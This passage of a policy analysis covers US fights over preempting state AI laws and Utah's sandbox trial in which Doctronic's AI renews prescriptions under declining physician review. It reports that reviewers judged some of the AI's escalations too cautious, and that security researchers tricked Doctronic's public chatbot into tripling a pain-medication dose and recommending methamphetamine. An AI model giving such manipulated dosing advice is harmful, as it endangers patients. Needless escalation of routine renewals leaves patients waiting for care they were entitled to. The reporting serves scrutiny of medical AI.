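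In a November 2025 statement to the Senate's health committee, the AMA warned that fragmented or duplicative rules could hinder adoption, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA outlines 4 AI policy priorities*. The AMA had used almost the same words in July, directly after urging federal bodies to "act in concert", so its complaint was at least partly about poor coordination among federal agencies and is not clear support for preemption.

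Opponents of the moratorium replied that Congress had no national standard ready to replace the state laws. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* included an opinion article in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned of "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". Amodei's view carries some weight because his company stood to save money if state laws lapsed. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, called a broad moratorium "irresponsible" while Congress failed to act.

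Under the moratorium, the FDA would still have reviewed devices, and federal privacy and discrimination laws would still have applied. But the FDA does not require clinics to tell patients that AI wrote a message, and it does not control what insurers pay for. The opponents were right about the moratorium, because it would have suspended state rules without replacing them. Their argument is much weaker against a federal law that sets its own standards.

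### The executive order of December 2025

That autumn, Republicans again promoted language to stop states from enforcing AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in November in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. House leaders hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but the final version left it out.

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. In it he called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and complained that fifty sets of rules were especially hard on start-ups. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relied mainly on lawsuits and conditions on federal funding. It directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary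 to publish a list of "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list would lose some of their broadband funds, and federal agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.

The order also asked the president's advisers to draft a law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws but exempt some subjects, including child safety and states' own use of AI. Medicine was not among the exemptions, though the advisers could add to them. A reprimand for careless prescribing would be unlikely to count as a state AI law. A duty to tell patients about AI was more at risk, because the order singled out laws that compel companies deploying AI to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment.

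The AMA's *Dec. 19, 2025* (2025), another bulletin on national policy, explained to members that the order sought to limit state lawmakers' ability to regulate AI. It described the task force, the funding restrictions and the exceptions without supporting or opposing the order.

### The proposals of 2026

The White House published its non-binding recommendations to Congress on 20 March 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026). According to the law firm Steptoe, they would override state AI laws but preserve generally applicable laws and laws on consumer protection, fraud and child safety. Medical boards could still discipline doctors, and patients could still sue for malpractice. A ban on AI therapy would be in doubt unless the state could present it as consumer protection.

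In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that federal law would, under the statement, implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the state law conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The courts would ultimately decide the dispute.

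Colorado's AI Act of 2024 placed duties on those who develop or use high-risk AI. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had decided those cases, the governor signed a replacement based on notice to consumers. EPIC complained that the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill proposing a narrower kind of preemption that would last three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would apply to state laws on AI development (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026), which would leave out most rules about what happens in a clinic.

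Their FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: openness about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would preserve generally applicable law and state rules for those who deploy or use AI. All three rules tested against the House moratorium would probably survive this bill. The reprimand comes under general law, and the duty to disclose AI messages falls on the clinic that uses the program. The ban on AI therapy is less certain to survive because the company offering the therapy may also have developed the software, though a ban does not obviously fall within any of the three areas. A state law requiring developers to report patient injuries would be less likely to survive.

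Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and in November 2026 Trahan proposed changing the bill to "floor preemption", under which a state law would stand if it protected people more than the federal one. Someone would have to decide which state laws qualify. If federal law required a developer to report deaths within a week, and a state required reports of all injuries within a month, it would be hard to say which law was more protective.

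The liability shield that the AMA wants for doctors could reach further into state law than the FRONTIER Act. If Congress enacted the shield, it would override state malpractice law, which the FRONTIER Act and the White House's recommendations would largely leave alone.

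## Whether a state may let AI treat patients without a doctor

A state's power to regulate medicine also lets it relax its own rules. Utah did so in January 2026, when it launched a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions. Doctors check every renewal at first and would later check only a sample. The system would then become autonomous clinical AI, meaning software that diagnoses, prescribes or treats without a clinician approving each decision. By November 2026 the trial had not reached that stage.

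### The rules Utah agreed not to enforce

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and let it temporarily waive regulations so that companies could test AI products under agreed conditions, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox. The office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed a twelve-month agreement with Doctronic in October 2025.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026) lets Doctronic's AI authorise a pharmacist to supply a prescription renewal. The division will not act against the company for practising without a licence as long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement. It also will not discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI, provided the clinician has no direct contact with the patient. Once doctors stop approving each renewal, a bad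 renewal might therefore put nobody's licence at risk. Patients can still sue, and the office can end the agreement at any time.

### How a renewal works

Suppose a woman in rural Utah who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure has run out of refills and cannot see a doctor for weeks. She opens a free account with Doctronic, proves her identity and photographs the label on her pill bottle. The system checks a national prescription database for a more recent prescription. It then asks her whether the drug is working, what else she takes, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or the right laboratory tests. If her answers fit the guidelines, it authorises a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they conflict or suggest a complication, it passes her case to a doctor.

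The system cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It works from an agreed list of 191 drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A routine request can still involve a risky drug, because the list includes antidepressants and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding.

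The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

Doctronic's proposal lists what the company will measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum score for the system. State officials later said the company must show that the system is safe before moving to the next phase.

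### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the trial immediately. They wrote that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision, because the prescriber has to check for side effects and new drug interactions, adjust the dose if necessary and make sure the drug still works. Without these checks, they wrote, patients could stay on outdated treatment "for months or years".

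Lisinopril can raise potassium levels and affect the kidneys, so doctors monitor patients with blood tests. Doctronic's system asks about tests, but the woman may misremember when she last had one, while a doctor with her medical record could see that she was overdue for one. At a meeting in May, the board's chair, Alan Smith, warned that the AI's interpretation could only be as good as the information it received, and that patients sometimes leave things out, according to minutes from the Utah Medical Board (2026).

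The board's argument is weaker if doctors do not make these checks either. Doctronic asserts in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical interaction with the patient. For those patients, the AI's questions might be an improvement. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy took into account how much information prescribers usually have when it considered whether to make access to the patient's health record a condition of the trial.

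The state rejected the board's demand within a day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office replied that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. They denied that the state had a financial interest in the outcome and criticised the board members for acting outside a public meeting. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle made a similar point about physician oversight in Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions*.

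Review by a doctor was a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but it did not address the board's concern about later phases, because the trial is meant to test whether the state can remove that review.

### Why the board could not stop the trial

The officials reminded the board that it serves "in an advisory capacity" to the licensing division and the Department of Commerce, which also includes the AI office. The legislature had given that office the power to waive rules, the licensing division had agreed to the waiver, and the board had no veto.

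A state's authority over medicine is therefore different from its medical board's. Boards in some other states are more independent and might be harder to bypass, but a legislature can change any board's powers by amending the medical practice act. This also limits what boards would gain from defeating federal preemption, because a federal law that left medicine to the states would protect Utah's trial as much as another state's ban on AI prescribing.

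The board still had some influence. On 21 May it unanimously ratified the letter and asked for a joint meeting with the AI office. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, lists changes to the trial, including outside validation of the data, stronger requirements on health records and continuity of care, clearer liability terms and the removal of one drug from the list. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, later told Fierce Healthcare that his office and the board had formed a joint working group.

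### What the early results show

In May the state published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare reported that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When they did not, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of cases. When the AI declined to renew and escalated a case on clinical grounds, reviewers thought it was right 69 percent of the time and too cautious the rest.

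The state's slides reported that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with one another. But the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They also relied on information the AI had gathered, so they could have agreed with a recommendation without knowing that the patient had left out something important. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, told the board's chair that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe for independent use.

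The remaining 3 percent matters more as doctors review fewer renewals. At that rate, if the AI recommended 1,000 renewals, about 30 would be ones that neither doctor would have approved without more information. Doctors reviewing a 5 to 10 percent sample would on average see no more than three of those 30. Most of the 30 might be harmless. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status update from about three months into the trial. Doctronic's analyses had rated the AI's disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst.

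These results are better evidence than the agreement rate of more than 99 percent that the state had cited earlier. That figure seems to come from a study that both of Doctronic's founders helped write and that the company described in its proposal. The study compared the AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. Their treatment plans matched in 99.2 percent of cases and their leading diagnoses in 81 percent, but treating urgent-care patients is different from renewing long-term medication.

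Security researchers also tricked Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment, Axios reported. The renewal system has some separate safeguards, which the state says include hard stops against dispensing controlled substances.

There is less evidence that patients benefit. Officials planned to measure most outcomes in later phases, so in the three-month update they had only anecdotes, such as those about help in several languages and at any hour.

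*States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported on 4 November that a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request in Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals. After ten months, the trial was still in the phase designed for its first 250 patients. The agreement's original twelve months had run out in October, so the state has presumably used its option to extend it once, for up to a year. Some coverage has given the impression that the AI already works alone. For example, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) said that Utah had let a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor.

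Utah has granted a similar waiver to another company, Legion Health, for renewals of psychiatric drugs. Pavelle said that Doctronic had talked to regulators in Arizona, and that Texas and Wyoming had comparable schemes.

### The case for letting AI treat patients

The main argument for AI prescribing is that many people cannot easily see a clinician. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. Medical Economics (2026) cited a projected national shortage of up to 86,000 physicians by 2036. If the woman in the example stops taking lisinopril because nobody will renew it, her blood pressure and risk of stroke will probably rise, so a slightly less careful renewal could be much better for her than none.

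Renewals solve only part of the access problem. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and he attributed about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription. By his account, that share includes people who cannot afford their medicine, who may need a cheaper drug more than a faster renewal. The service also does not help people who have never been diagnosed. Helping them would require AI to diagnose and start treatment, which is riskier.

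Another argument is that a state should judge AI by its performance rather than by whether it holds a credential. A medical licence shows that a doctor once met the state's requirements, perhaps decades ago. A state can test software on thousands of cases of the kind it will handle and keep a log of every decision. If the software made fewer serious mistakes than the doctors now doing the work, requiring a doctor's approval could leave patients worse off.

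However, regulators would have to decide what counts as good enough. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked in Tanner's article whether 95, 80 or 70 percent accuracy would be enough for a program that detects sepsis. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he said. An overall score could also hide the most serious errors, since one missed drug interaction can do more harm than many needless referrals. The software might also change after it is tested.

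Critics of licensing also suspect doctors of protecting their incomes. Economists have long argued that licensing can raise a profession's earnings by keeping competitors out. All eleven signers of the Utah board's letter were clinicians, eight of them physicians and three physician assistants. The board's two public members did not sign it, but both attended the May meeting where the board unanimously ratified it, so clinicians were probably not its only supporters.

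Many doctors would also be glad to stop handling renewals. Doctronic's proposal cites an AMA article on how physicians could save two hours a day by writing prescriptions that last a year. Such prescriptions would help some patients without any AI. The suspicion that doctors are acting out of self-interest would be more plausible if AI threatened to take over diagnosis, which is closer to the core of their job. Doctronic has a financial interest too, since it sells video visits with doctors for $39, but neither side's motives can show whether AI renewals are safe.

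### What federal law would still require

Utah can waive only its own rules, and federal law also restricts prescribing to licensed practitioners. Doctronic may meet this requirement because its agreement provides for a clinician to be the named prescriber, but it is less clear whether that would be enough if the clinician had never looked at the case.

The FDA might also regulate the system as a medical device. In the final phase no professional would check most renewals, so the exemption for clinical decision support software might not apply.

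The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, H.R. 238, would remove the federal obstacle to AI prescribing. Under the bill, an AI system could count as a practitioner if a state statute authorised it to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the system. Each state would still decide whether to allow AI prescribing. The bill would not require a state to get its medical board's consent.

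Some advocates want states to go further than temporary waivers. The Cicero Institute, a policy organisation in Austin, Texas, has written a model state law for an autonomous AI provider. A permanent law like this could give companies more certainty than a trial that officials can cancel at any time, but it would also make permission harder to withdraw if problems emerged.

### The AMA's response in 2026

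A resolution that a physician submitted to the AMA's section for private practices in March 2026 mentions both Utah's trial and the Cicero proposal. In *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, Tyroch (2026) asked the AMA to write model legislation against substituting AI for a physician in prescribing or managing care. Tyroch also sought a model law to stop the FSMB from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". But the FSMB cannot license anyone, so a ban would have to apply to the states' licensing authorities to have much effect.

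Pierce reports in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that the policy the AMA's House of Delegates adopted in June grew out of a request from the Texas Medical Association. The Texas association opposes AI as an independent tool for diagnosis or prescribing. Under the AMA's policy, AI tools used in care must work within a physician-led team, at the direction of the treating physician, and must have auditable data showing that they are safe and effective. Even with excellent data, the final phase of Utah's trial would probably not meet these conditions, because the patient's own doctor would not be directing the renewal.

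In October the AMA published a framework for agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Bruce (2026) reported in Becker's Hospital Review that AI must "earn clinical authority through evidence" under this framework, which includes four questions to guide decisions on liability and licensure. This suggests AI could gain some clinical authority if the evidence were good enough. An earlier AMA policy, reproduced with Tyroch's resolution, also allowed for a little such authority by stating that a qualified physician should be able to override AI in medical decisions "with few exceptions".

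The AMA then adopted its November policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence. In a press release headed "don't call it doctor", the AMA described a clear line between AI as a supporting tool and the practice of medicine.

### Whether authorising a task differs from granting a licence

The October framework and the November policy are compatible if a state can authorise AI to do a particular task without licensing it to practise medicine. Utah's agreement is an example, and is much narrower than a physician's licence. It covers one task and a fixed list of drugs, it expires, and the state can cancel it without proving misconduct.

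The distinction is harder to maintain in law. Under a definition like New York's, a system that prescribes even one drug may be practising medicine. Calling the permission an authorisation would not change that unless the legislature also changed the definition or made an exception. This is why Utah had to promise not to enforce its rules on unlicensed practice.

The distinction would also matter less as a state authorised more tasks. If a state let a system renew prescriptions, then adjust doses, order tests and finally diagnose common illnesses, the system would be doing much of a family doctor's work without a licence. The November policy would still stop the state from calling the system a physician, but patients would rely on it much as they rely on a physician.

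Refusing to license AI has a practical benefit if it makes the state name someone else as responsible. Under existing AMA policy, developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, although a medical board could not discipline them.

### The FSMB's workgroup and the July letter

The FSMB's 2024 guidance holds doctors responsible for the AI they choose to use. This rule is hard to apply when no doctor chose the tool or approved the decision. By May 2026 the FSMB had announced a workgroup on AI in medical practice, especially tools that perform clinical functions with "limited or no direct physician supervision".

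The workgroup is to write a report and draft recommendations or model guidelines for the boards. It will examine regulatory sandboxes, services that sell AI care directly to consumers, and the evidence on safety. It will also consider what standards of care should apply to AI tools, which could take the FSMB beyond its earlier position that boards regulate physicians, not technology. The FSMB said it would announce the members and timetable later.

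The Utah dispute had already come up at the FSMB's annual conference, where many attendees shared the Utah board's view of Doctronic, according to one of its members. In July, Public Citizen and ten other organisations urged the FSMB to press boards to oppose AI prescription renewals until regulators had reviewed their legality and safety. They wanted every renewal to remain attributable to a clinician who had meaningfully reviewed the patient's circumstances. They also wanted companies to keep records of the information the AI used, what it recommended and how the clinician responded (Public Citizen, 2026).

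The groups warned that even a doctor who must approve every renewal may start approving them without proper review, especially under pressure to work quickly. This is a problem for the current phase of Utah's trial as well as the later ones. Records of how often doctors reject the AI's advice would help detect this, although a low rejection rate could mean either that the doctors are careless or that the AI is good. An auditor could tell the difference by inserting some deliberately flawed recommendations and counting how many the doctors catch.

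The letter also called on state technology officials to defer to medical boards on the practice of medicine. The FSMB can recommend this but cannot require states to do it. In Utah, the legislature would have to give the medical board a new power over such trials.
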